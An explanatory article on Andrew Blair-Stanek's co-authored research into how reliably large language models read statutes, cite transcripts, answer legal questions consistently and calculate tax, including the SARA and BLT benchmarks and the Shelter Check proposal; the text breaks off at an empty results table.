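# Andrew Blair-Stanek on relying on large language models in legal practice

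## Andrew Blair-Stanek and the sources of his views

Andrew Blair-Stanek is a law professor at the University of Maryland and a computer scientist. He tests how well AI systems read and apply law, especially tax law. The University of Maryland's *Andrew Blair-Stanek* page lists a mathematics degree from Princeton, work as a software design engineer at Microsoft, a 2008 law degree from Yale, a clerkship with a federal appeals judge and tax practice in Washington. He was already a professor when he earned his doctorate in computer science from Johns Hopkins University in 2026.

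In 2015, before he wrote about AI, Blair-Stanek published a law review article on using intellectual property law to counter tax avoidance. By April 2023 he had combined the two interests. BigDATAwire (2023) described him that month as a tax attorney studying for a PhD in the program of Benjamin Van Durme, an AI specialist at Johns Hopkins. Both men belonged to the team behind Shelter Check, a proposed AI system for finding tax-minimization strategies before taxpayers use them. Such strategies combine transactions and legal rules and are meant to lower a tax bill, whether or not a court would uphold them. Blair-Stanek's Georgetown Law profile still lists finding these strategies before taxpayers do as his research interest. The team's third regular member is Nils Holzenberger, a computer scientist at Télécom Paris.

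Their joint work suggests that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are not dependable enough for legal work as companies sell them. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) found that the best public models were poor at simple look-ups in legal documents, and *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that models could name different winners when given the identical dispute twice. Training on a specific task can fix some of these problems. In *BLT*, it made even a small model nearly perfect at the look-ups. The models' growing skill is both a help and a threat to tax authorities. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) want to help the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) find abusive strategies, but concede that the same research might help taxpayers who are looking for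 them.

### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers prompts in ordinary language. A lawyer can paste in a lease and ask which clause makes the tenant pay for repairs. This is zero-shot use because the prompt contains no worked examples. If the lawyer first shows the model two other leases with the right clause picked out, the prompt is two-shot. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand questions about contracts with their correct answers. It changes the model itself, whereas examples in a prompt help only with that prompt.

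Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a high temperature, two requests for the same indemnity clause will probably produce two different drafts. At zero, the drafts should be as similar as the system can make them, so researchers who want repeatable results usually choose zero. A hallucination is a false claim or invented source stated as fact in a model's output, such as a citation to a nonexistent case.

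Statutory reasoning means applying the rules in a statute to the facts of a case. Under section 7703(a)(2) of the US tax code, for instance, a person legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married. If Alice and Bob marry in April 2012 and divorce in September 2017, the provision doesn't apply to Alice for 2012, because there was no decree yet. Working this out isn't hard for a lawyer, but it requires finding the right provision, reading it exactly and getting the dates in order.

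### SARA

Alice and Bob come from SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a set of 376 invented cases. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built it to measure this skill and described it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They thought law posed a particular problem for the language software of the time, which learned from patterns that recur across a great deal of text, because a statute states a rule only once.

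The rules in SARA come from nine sections of the tax code, covering the tax on individuals, marital status, dependents, exemptions and deductions, and employment. SARA leaves out very specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and the sections are edited so that none refers to anything outside the nine. It keeps the original numbering despite the cuts, so it has a section 63(d) and a section 63(f) but no 63(e). Two short cases were written by hand for each subsection, one where the rule applies and one where it does not, for a total of 276 yes-or-no cases. A law professor checked that they were coherent and plausible. Another 100 cases require calculating how much tax somebody owes, which can take the whole set of statutes and some arithmetic.

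The authors also translated every rule and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the resulting program got every case right. Each question in SARA therefore has one answer that follows from the text, so a model's wrong answer cannot be excused on the ground that lawyers might disagree.

SARA's answers, however, do not reflect actual tax law. The authors warned in 2020 that they had simplified the statutes and that Congress had since repealed, amended or inflation-adjusted some of the originals. They repeated the warning in 2023, after OpenAI had presented a SARA case as a real tax example, in an article whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Can ChatGPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). SARA also omits much of tax lawyers' work, particularly interpreting regulations and earlier court decisions. A high score would show that a model can follow tidy written rules but would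 leave much legal work untested.

### The GPT-3 study

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) used SARA to test text-davinci-003, the most capable version of GPT-3 then open to outside users. OpenAI has since replaced that model many times, so its scores are out of date. The kind of mistake it made is still relevant, because *BLT* later tested for something very similar.

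They left out the tax-amount cases because GPT-3 was bad at calculating with large numbers, and tested it on 100 yes-or-no cases with the temperature at zero. Some prompts were zero-shot, and others began with either the four solved cases most similar to the question or ten solved cases whose reasoning a person had written out. They ran every version with and without the text of the statute. They also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to all but the ten-case prompt, as other researchers had found that this sentence improved answers on a range of tasks.

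| Correct answers out of 100 | Statute, "step by step" | Statute only | "Step by step" only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 65 | 71 | 49 | 38 |
| Four similar solved cases | 60 | 48 | 48 | 53 |
| Ten solved cases with reasoning | not run | 57 | not run | 57 |

Guessing would score about 50, and the previous record, set by an older type of model that needed more human help, was 59. GPT-3's best score, 71, came from the simplest prompt that included the law. It was the only one of the ten scores to beat the old record by a statistically significant margin (p ≈ 0.038), and the improvement is less certain than it looks because picking the best of ten attempts tends to exaggerate a result. The more informative finding is that the same model's scores on the same questions ranged from 38 to 71 depending on the prompt.

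In one example of this problem, Charlie is Bob's father, Dorothy is Bob's mother, and Alice marries Charlie in 2018. The question was whether Alice bears a relationship to Bob under section 152(d)(2)(C), which covers a father, a mother or an ancestor of either. The next item, (d)(2)(D), covers stepparents. GPT-3 correctly inferred that Alice was Bob's stepmother but then answered yes, in effect applying (D) to a question about (C), even though the prompt included both provisions. A lawyer would find this error odd because GPT-3 got the family relationship right, which took some inference, but failed to match a letter to a line of text.

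Blair-Stanek and his co-authors tested whether GPT-3 might be confusing the statute in the prompt with one it partly remembered from training. They gave it the text of 530 sections from across the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, and asked where each came from. It named the correct title (the Code's largest division) for 63% of them and the exact section for 13%. Given a citation and asked for the text, it never recited a section exactly, though it always produced something in the style of Congress. It recognised eight of SARA's nine sections. The SARA scores therefore reflected both memory and reasoning, and the co-authors knew of no way to separate the two.

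So they wrote statutes that no model could have seen, with nonsense words for the legal terms. In one of these, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or any "frestes". They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. The answer is no, because portles fall under subsection (c), and a reader can see this without knowing what a portle is. GPT-3 summarised all three subsections more or less correctly but answered yes.

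On statutes of that size, the simplest the authors made, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time zero-shot, where guessing would again give 50%. With four alternatives in each definition instead of two, accuracy fell to 69%. Of the 2,272 errors the authors counted in tests with nonsense words, 2,204 were cases where GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. Writing the same definitions as numbered sentences gave almost identical results, so the layout of the statutes did not cause the errors. Accuracy did depend on how the question was phrased. It was 77% when the question was whether a section was "applicable" to Alexis, and 52% when it was whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" the section.

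GPT-3 did much better when the prompt included two worked examples. It correctly answered all 1,000 questions about the simplest statutes and 81% of those about statutes with three alternatives at each of three levels, which are still far simpler than many real statutes. But it still sometimes made its earlier mistake. In one of these runs, it was asked about section 1001(c)(2) and answered from the definition in (b)(2).

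Blair-Stanek and colleagues concluded that the zero-shot result raised doubts about GPT-3's "ability to handle basic legal work". That seems fair for GPT-3, because the invented statutes had no ambiguity, exceptions or negation. They were easier than real law in nearly every respect, and a tool that misreads one a fifth of the time needs somebody checking its work. A test of GPT-3 cannot settle how far the doubt applies to later models. The rise from 78% to 100% after two examples already suggested the other half of the researchers' view, that some of these failures can be fixed.

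### What he has said, and with whom

Blair-Stanek's public statements on AI and law from 2022 onward are mostly academic papers and articles in Tax Notes, a journal for tax professionals. The main ones are these:

- December 2022, Tax Notes article: Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek (2022), in *Shelter Check*, propose using AI to find tax-minimization strategies so that Congress or the Treasury can shut them down.
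- April 2023, press interview: he talks about the same project in Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*.
- June 2023, conference paper: the GPT-3 study.
- August 2023, Tax Notes article: Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) reply to OpenAI's use of a SARA case in its GPT-4 launch.
- November 2023, paper: *BLT*, which a workshop on legal language processing published in 2024.
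- Early 2025, conference paper: the study of unstable answers, with Van Durme only.
- August 2025, conference paper: *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, in print in 2026.
- November 2025, Tax Notes article: the three announce a new tax strategy that an OpenAI model devised. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) carries an extract.

Very few of these views are Blair-Stanek's alone. Every AI paper on his faculty page has at least one co-author, and his solo articles are on other subjects, such as taxation in a crisis or patent law. Press coverage of the group tends to quote sources other than him. BigDATAwire quoted Van Durme, Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023) quoted Holzenberger, and the University of Maryland law school's news item on *BLT*, *Andrew Blair-Stanek Stays on the Cutting Edge of Research into AI*, quoted the paper.

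The remaining source is the Fox Business interview from the spring of 2023, which is only a few sentences long. He said ordinary taxpayers had nothing to worry about, because the project was aimed at very large corporations with brilliant accountants. He was unsettled that big law firms or the four largest accounting firms might already be building AI to look for loopholes, "and we have no idea about it". A search for interviews, podcasts and talks from 2025 and 2026 found none. His recorded views on whether lawyers and judges should rely on large language models are all in work he co-wrote with Van Durme and, in most cases, Holzenberger.

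## His warnings to lawyers and courts

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors warn lawyers and courts mainly about careless reading and inconsistent answers. A study he co-wrote on unsupported legal analysis also supports caution, but its evidence is weaker.

### Errors in simple look-ups

The first warning comes from BLT (Basic Legal Text), a benchmark that Blair-Stanek and colleagues built partly because GPT-3 had applied the wrong paragraph of a tax statute. Each prompt contains a document and a question that a careful reader could answer by looking at the document, with almost no legal reasoning.

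Some of the documents are depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before trial. Court reporters number every line, and lawyers cite the testimony by page and line. The authors collected 33,176 lines of real transcripts from federal court files and renumbered them, in case a model's training data included the originals. The other documents are sections of the US Code and invented statutes like those in the GPT-3 study.

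Most of the tasks come in pairs. The model must quote the text at a given citation, and supply the citation for a given text. With statutes, it must also find where the document defines a term, or name the term that a particular subsection defines. In another task, the authors make a small change to real law, such as altering a number or turning a "shall" into a "may", and then ask for the text of that provision. A model that recites the original has ignored the amendment its user pasted in. There are 11 tasks in all, with 100 test questions for each task at each document length.

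In one example, when asked for the exact text of line 7 of a deposition page with only 15 lines, GPT-4o gave line 6, "Q. That's what you referred to a medical", instead of line 7, "invoice, is the claims data?" It got 13% of questions like this wrong. Opposing lawyers look up the cited lines when they evaluate a motion, so a mistake like this is likely to embarrass whoever filed it.

The scores below are averages across the 11 tasks. They are now history, because newer models have replaced all of these.

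| Length of transcripts used | GPT-4 | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 pages | 92.5% | 86.2% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| 5 to 15 pages | 70.6% | 73.8% | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| 25 or 40 pages | not run | 66.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 30 to 80 pages | not run | 48.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| 100 or 130 pages | not run | 34.5% | 72.2% | not run |
| 120 or 140 pages | not run | 19.7% | 50.1% | not run |

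Length reduced accuracy more than anything else. GPT-4 lost more than 20 points at the first increase in length, and a single witness's deposition often runs to over 100 pages. On the longest transcripts, GPT-4o quoted the requested line correctly 10% of the time. GPT-4o did improve at one step, although the authors write that every model got worse with each increase in length, but the overall trend is clear. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may also have seen the answers in training, because the authors put BLT online in November 2023, several months before those models' training data ends.

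The wording and order of the prompt also affected accuracy. GPT-4 found the right page and line for a piece of testimony 82% of the time when the question came after the transcript, and 99% when it came before. But putting the question first made GPT-4 worse on seven of the 11 tasks, and its accuracy at finding definitions in the US Code fell from 98% to 71%. When GPT-4 was asked to quote a transcript line, adding an instruction to include nothing from the lines on either side lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. A skilled user could therefore beat some of the scores in the table, but would have to know which phrasing suited which task. Blair-Stanek and his coauthors doubt that many lawyers will go to the trouble.

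With the amended statutes, the models sometimes recited the old law. On 1,000 fresh questions, GPT-4-turbo did so 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. This error was rarer but may be harder to catch, because a lawyer checking the answer would see genuine but outdated statutory language.

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors want scores at or near 100%, not just averages above 90%, because the questions they test are only steps in bigger jobs, such as drafting a motion that cites a witness's testimony. A model that cannot do the step will generally get the job wrong. If a brief has 30 citations and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is about 40%. The authors also expect a paralegal to score near 100%, which is plausible, though they did not test any. When a law firm executive compared the technology to "a very smart paralegal", they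 replied that models were more like "sloppy paralegals".

Ordinary software can fetch a numbered line of a transcript perfectly, and a model could call it as a tool, as it might call a calculator. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors answer that lawyers don't want to look up lines by number. A lawyer might want the model to add a citation proving that the plaintiff receives psychological care, and the proof might be a line where the plaintiff says "I have therapy tomorrow". Text matching won't find that line. Blair-Stanek's team is right about finding the passage, but less convincing about citing it. Once a model has picked out the sentence about therapy, a simple program could supply the line number or check the model's. This would catch many of the errors that BLT counts, since GPT-4's wrong answers on transcripts were mostly off by a single line.

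Newer models still vary in how accurately they judge whether a source supports a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 97.7% on easy citations in legal briefs but 64% on hard ones with the basic prompt.

### What fine-tuning fixed

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an old, cheap model, on 9,900 BLT questions with their answers. Before fine-tuning, it had the lowest average of the seven models they tested on the shortest documents. Fine-tuning raised its average on the test questions from 66.3% to 99.7%, higher than that of every larger model. Its score rose from 32% to 99% on quoting a transcript line and from 38% to 100% on quoting a provision of an invented statute, and it scored at least 98% on every task.

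This is good evidence that the look-up errors were not a permanent limit of the technology, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning would fix them in a law office. The same code generated the training and test questions, so the model was trained on the wording and layouts used in the test. The published scores for the fine-tuned model also cover only the shortest documents, where the original models had done best.

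Blair-Stanek and his co-authors ran a better test of the training by checking whether it helped with a different task, SARA's 276 yes-or-no tax cases. GPT-3.5-turbo got 150 right (54.3%) before fine-tuning and 168 (60.9%) after. In one case, Alice and Bob are married, Alice dies in July 2014, and the question is whether section 2(b)(2)(C) applies to Bob that year. The provision treats a taxpayer as married at the end of the year if his spouse died during it. The original model quoted the right provision but then turned to the separate definition of a "surviving spouse", which depends on having a dependent child at home, and gave no definite answer. The fine-tuned model applied only (C) and correctly answered yes.

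The improvement is small. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, a gap of 18 cases has roughly a 12% probability of arising by chance. A case-by-case comparison might give a firmer result, but the authors do not report one. The fine-tuned model still got 39% of the questions wrong, compared with about 50% for guessing. If misplaced citations had been the main reason for failure on SARA, near-perfect look-up should have helped more. Either most of the difficulty lay elsewhere or the new skill did not carry over well to a different kind of prompt. Both possibilities are discouraging for a firm that hopes to train a model on simple exercises and then trust it with clients' problems.

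Blair-Stanek and his co-authors warn in their ethics statement that even if a model gets 100% on BLT, "that does not mean the LLM can handle legal matters". They also cite research by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which a small model with some legal training beat GPT-4 on certain legal tasks. Such an advantage may not last as general models improve. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, two models with "Legal" in their names came 15th and 33rd, behind several general-purpose models.

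### Different answers to the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme begin their study of instability with James Shull, a Virginia judge who they say resolved a child custody case by tossing a coin and was permanently removed from the bench. They write that leading models resemble him because chance plays some part in how the models decide difficult questions. Justice Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, described the coin toss more narrowly, as deciding which parent would get the preferred share of a holiday visitation period. The court removed Shull both for this and for having a woman lower her pants in the courtroom to show her wounds, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Removed For Demeaning Litigants*. But Shull conceded that the coin toss was wrong, and the paper's comparison doesn't depend on the other charges.

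Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wanted test questions on which good lawyers could disagree. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented, leaving out very short and very long cases and those that depended on state law. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. It changed the names and was instructed not to hint at who had won. The researchers then asked three models every question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature to zero and chose the other available settings to minimize randomness.

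They measured stability as the share of the 20 calls that returned the more common answer. If a model picks one party 14 times and the other party six times, its stability on that question is 70%. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

| Model | Unstable on | Share of questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
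| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% | not reported |

OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so some variation was to be expected. The researchers tested it on only 50 questions because of the cost, so the 28% could be off by 12 points either way.

One question came from a dispute over a Colorado law that barred people from obtaining certain criminal records for direct advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery program wanted the records to write to people facing traffic and alcohol charges. Claude 3.5's answers on who should win split 11 to 9, GPT-4o's split 12 to 8, and Gemini 1.5's split 10 to 10, which is about what coin flips would produce.

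On many questions, a model labelled unstable rarely changes its answer. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, the chance that this answer appears at least once in 20 calls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the model will probably count as unstable. Yet a lawyer who asked it the question twice would get conflicting answers less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions just below 100% stability, so the headline figures make them seem more erratic than a typical user would find them. Conversely, a model that gives its less common answer 1% of the time has an 82% chance of being labelled perfectly stable.

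The models agreed with the courts about half the time, roughly what a coin toss would achieve. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had not expected a high score, because the cases had divided the judges themselves. They report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance and Gemini 1.5 worse, with statistical significance. That significance is doubtful, because their margin of error, just under one point, is what 10,000 independent answers would give, and they had 20 very similar answers to each of 500 questions. A more realistic margin is about four points, which leaves none of the three models clearly different from chance. The models also agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, far more than with the courts. One explanation the researchers offer is that o1's summaries tilted the questions towards one side. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do with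 the full briefs.

One of the researchers' own findings complicates the coin comparison. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In the Colorado case, the result depended on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required, and a model could reasonably answer that either way. Human judges also weigh arguments differently, which is why these cases had dissents. The study didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show that they are less consistent than a judge would be if he could decide the same case 20 times without remembering the earlier attempts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) did make a human comparison on a different legal task, and found that models' interpretations differed from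 human judgments.

Even so, the closeness of the cases doesn't fully explain the instability. If it did, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions. Only 24 questions were unstable in all three, compared with about 12 expected if the models' instability were unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model or another.

The stronger practical argument is about what users expect. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme believe that most lawyers, judges and law clerks assume these systems give the same answer every time, as most software does. They cite no survey, but the assumption is natural. Shull tossed his coin in open court, but a judge who sees a single well-argued answer has no sign that asking again might produce an equally well-argued answer for the other side. A lawyer who knows the answers can vary could keep asking until one favors the side they prefer.

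The researchers say their results suggest "caution before using these LLMs in real-world legal applications". They don't propose a ban or any particular safeguard, though their method suggests a simple one, which is to ask a hard question several times and treat differing answers as a sign that the point is unsettled. The percentages should not be applied to routine legal questions, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

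In 2025 the two researchers could only list possible reasons why answers vary even at temperature zero, because the companies keep the details private. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out a more specific explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the machine adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Sometimes that difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. It also cites evidence that a model running on a user's own machines can give identical outputs if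 the settings are controlled.

Companies could therefore probably remove much of this variation, but that would not make the answers better founded. On the Colorado question, a repeatable model would choose the same side every time, and the user would lose the only clue that it could easily have chosen the other side.

### Unsupported legal analysis

*Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024), a study of unsupported analysis that Blair-Stanek co-wrote, found what the authors call hallucinations in about 80% of the passages examined, a more alarming headline figure than in either of the other studies. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote 500 passages each. For each passage, the model received part of a real court opinion, with extracts from the cases to be cited, and wrote the next paragraph.

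However, they use the word broadly, to cover repetition, an informal style and badly formatted citations as well as false statements. The more relevant figure for a lawyer is 61%, the share of passages that did not match their sources. Such a passage might cite a case for a claim the case does not support, cite a case that does not exist, or leave out a case it should have cited. The researchers did not count every departure from the judge's own paragraph as a mistake, since there are many acceptable ways to write legal analysis.

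Both percentages are rough because another language model did the counting. The team labelled 40 passages by hand with the help of a co-author who is a tenured law professor, presumably Blair-Stanek. They used 20 as examples for the detector and 20 to test it. For the full count they chose a cheaper detector over the one that was best at identifying real hallucinations, although they had found that the cheaper one tended to report too many problems of every type. They suspected that the true rate was above 80% because this detector missed some problems internal to the text, which seems hard to reconcile with their finding that it over-reported every type.

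The best systems now seem to invent citations much less often. In *NitiBench+*, leading general models that could search the statutes cited no sections that didn't exist. But that measure only checks whether a section is real, so a lawyer still has to read the section to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

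## His views on AI in tax work and tax enforcement

Blair-Stanek is more hopeful in his work on tax than in his warnings to lawyers and courts. He and his co-authors would not trust a model to calculate a tax bill unchecked. But they want the government to use models to find tax-minimization strategies, and they worry that tax advisers will find them first.

### The GPT-4 demonstration

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream on March 14, 2023, and used tax as one of its examples. The presenter pasted roughly 16 pages of tax law into the prompt, followed by seven sentences about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who earned $36,991 and $41,990 in 2018. GPT-4 correctly gave their standard deduction as $24,000. It then calculated a tax bill of $10,597.68, which OpenAI presented as a success.

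The bill was wrong, and Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme traced the error to SARA in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). The facts matched one of SARA's cases, including a stray percent sign, and the pasted law was SARA's shortened version of the tax code. That version includes the larger standard deduction for 2018 to 2025 but leaves out section 1(j), which contains the lower tax rates for those years, and keeps rates from the 1990s instead. SARA's answer file gives $10,598 for this case, which is probably why OpenAI thought GPT-4 was right.

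The couple's taxable income was $54,981. The old rates were 15% on the first $36,900 and 28% on the rest, for a tax of $10,597.68. Under section 1(j), the rates were 10% on the first $19,050 and 12% on the rest, for a tax of $6,216.72. With section 1(j) restored and nothing else changed, GPT-4 recognised that it replaced the older rates for 2018 and gave the correct $6,216.72. GPT-4 had accurately applied the law OpenAI supplied, but that law omitted section 1(j). A couple who relied on the demonstration would have overpaid by more than $4,000.

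Blair-Stanek and his coauthors then ran GPT-4 on all 376 SARA cases. It got 186 of the 276 yes-or-no cases right, or 67%. It made one typical error in a case where Alice and Bob file a joint return and Bob has no income. Section 151(b) allows an exemption for a spouse only if the couple does not file jointly. GPT-4 allowed the exemption anyway and gave the joint return as one of its reasons.

In the 100 cases that ask for a tax bill, GPT-4 came within 10% of the right amount 76 times, within 1% 46 times and within a dollar 31 times. It declined to answer two. The authors read its reasoning in the 22 cases where it was off by 10% or more and found that every error was a misreading of the statute, with no mistakes in arithmetic. In ten cases GPT-4 denied a personal exemption for a year between 2010 and 2017, although the statute cuts the exemption to zero only from 2018. In seven it used the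 wrong standard deduction, and in two it overlooked the federal unemployment tax. None of these errors came from ambiguity in the law.

These scores are now out of date, but at the time Blair-Stanek and his co-authors called GPT-4 "a remarkable model" and its results "a large advance over what we thought possible just a few years ago". They also quoted the presenter's reminder to check with a tax adviser, and added, "Wise advice." Both reactions make sense. Getting a third of tax bills exactly right from raw statutes was impressive as research, but that accuracy is too low to rely on for a tax return.

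### Later results on SARA

Newer models do much better on SARA, although some may have been trained on the answers. Blair-Stanek did not write either of the two main studies that show this, but his regular collaborators co-wrote the first.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested three ways of using models to calculate SARA's 100 tax bills. In the first, the model gave an amount directly. In the second, it translated the statutes and the facts into a Prolog program, which then calculated the tax. In the third, it received SARA's handwritten Prolog version of the statutes and five similar solved cases, so it only had to translate the facts. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

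| Model | Direct answer | Model codes law and facts | Model codes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong | 87 right, 8 wrong |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 81 right, 13 wrong |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong | 86 right, 9 wrong |

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost a company that promised to cover them. They counted overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270, the average cost of filing a US return, whenever the system gave no answer. GPT-5's direct answers cost about $299 per return, more than the $270 it would cost to refuse every case. With the law already written as code, its cost fell to about $16. GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 in that setup but cost about $248 because its mistakes were more expensive, so the number of right answers doesn't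 show how bad the wrong ones are for a taxpayer. The margins of error on the $299 and $248 estimates are nearly as large as the estimates or larger, and the formula counts no cost for underpayments below $5,000, which makes every system look better.

SARA has been online since 2020, so its cases could be in newer models' training data. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for signs of this by asking models to pick out the original wording of SARA cases from close paraphrases. Corrected for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least 90% and GPT-4o's was about 25%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest on SARA's yes-or-no cases, at 95%.

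The researchers then changed the numbers in the statutes, the cases or both. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% when either changed, and to 73% when both did. GPT-4o's score stayed at about 80% throughout. When GPT-5 only translated the facts and a program applied the law, the score was 95% on every version. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the false statements in the altered cases gave a figure within 5% of the correct tax, which may have made them harder to reject. The result still matters for real tax work because thresholds and rates change often, so last year's answer is frequently wrong.

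Turning law into code now works very well for ordinary returns with the right model. *Law And Order* (2026) used this approach on returns for tax year 2025, with a step that repairs the code when it fails. The best of seven models scored 100%, but the worst got no returns right. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes models as accurate enough to justify discussing their deployment, but with persistent gaps in their reasoning.

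### How Shelter Check would work

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors built SARA partly as a step towards Shelter Check, which would have to read tax law to find loopholes in it. The 2022 Shelter Check proposal by Van Durme and colleagues is based on the observation that two harmless rules can combine into a tax-minimization strategy.

Their main example is a plan that the accounting firm PwC sold to US companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries. At the time, a company owed tax if its subsidiary paid the cash out as a dividend. Section 956 blocked an obvious way around this by also taxing the company if the subsidiary spent the cash on US property, such as stock in its parent. The taxable amount was the property's "basis", roughly its cost for tax purposes.

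The second rule came from a 1974 IRS ruling on different facts. It gave a corporation a basis of zero in stock that it received in exchange for its own stock. A low basis normally hurts taxpayers, because it makes the taxable gain larger when they sell. PwC had the US company set up a new US subsidiary. The foreign subsidiary gave this new company its cash, plus some of its own stock, and received the new company's stock in return. If the 1974 ruling applied, the foreign subsidiary had a basis of zero in the new company's stock, so the tax under section 956 was also zero, however much cash had moved to the US. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the plan became known.

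With Shelter Check, the IRS could have run the draft ruling against existing law in 1974 and seen the problem. Judges' clerks could do the same with draft opinions, and congressional staff with bills. Researchers and the Treasury could also search the law already in force. The system would look for tax strategies that courts would uphold as well as those they would reject, since both cost the government money. In one case, business owners combined a tax break for exporters with one for retirement accounts, and a federal appeals court allowed it because Congress had enacted both.

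Checking a new rule for tax strategies takes far less computing than searching all existing law for them. If there are 100,000 existing authorities and each strategy combines two authorities, checking a new rule requires 100,000 checks, while searching the existing law requires about five billion. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors feared that large accounting and law firms could afford the larger search more easily than academics or the IRS could.

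Blair-Stanek made the same point in the press, telling Fox Business in 2023 that if private firms were already using such tools, "we might start seeing decreases in corporate tax receipts" and in receipts from very wealthy people. He told Route Fifty that staff at state and local tax agencies and legislatures have no time to think through how somebody might exploit each rule. He called GPT-4 "much better at reasoning with legal statutes than GPT-3 was". He also thought tax suited AI because everything comes down to one number, whereas a question like whether to revoke a business license involves "squishy concepts" that people handle better.

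That last argument is only partly right. A single number gives a computer a clear goal, since it can find the plan with the lowest tax, but the number doesn't show whether that plan is legal. GPT-4's large errors on SARA were all about which rule applied, and courts judge tax strategies partly on whether a transaction's substance matches its form, which is about as vague as legal tests get.

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors proposed one immediate policy change, requiring US taxpayers to tell the IRS about tax strategies that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the general public. Taxpayers must already report certain transactions, including any that an adviser sold under a promise of secrecy. The proposal exempted public tools so that a lawyer who used Excel or the legal search service Westlaw would not have to report ordinary tax planning.

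The amount of money at stake is uncertain. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, citing an IRS document on the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. That gap includes plain cheating, which Shelter Check isn't meant to catch, and excludes the lawful planning it is meant to catch.

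### Testing models on tax strategies

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* tested how close models were to doing Shelter Check's work. The authors wrote out 36 known strategies step by step, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each took a tax expert at least nine hours because the public descriptions leave out the details needed to copy the scheme. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Llama 3.3 for comparison. Companies have since replaced these models.

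The first task was to judge strategies. The authors asked whether it was "correct" that a strategy met its goals. They asked separately whether this was "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid penalties. They also changed one step in each strategy so that it could not work, and asked again. The results below are for prompts without the experts' legal analysis.

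| Model | Real strategy viable | Real strategy correct | Broken strategy viable | Broken strategy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
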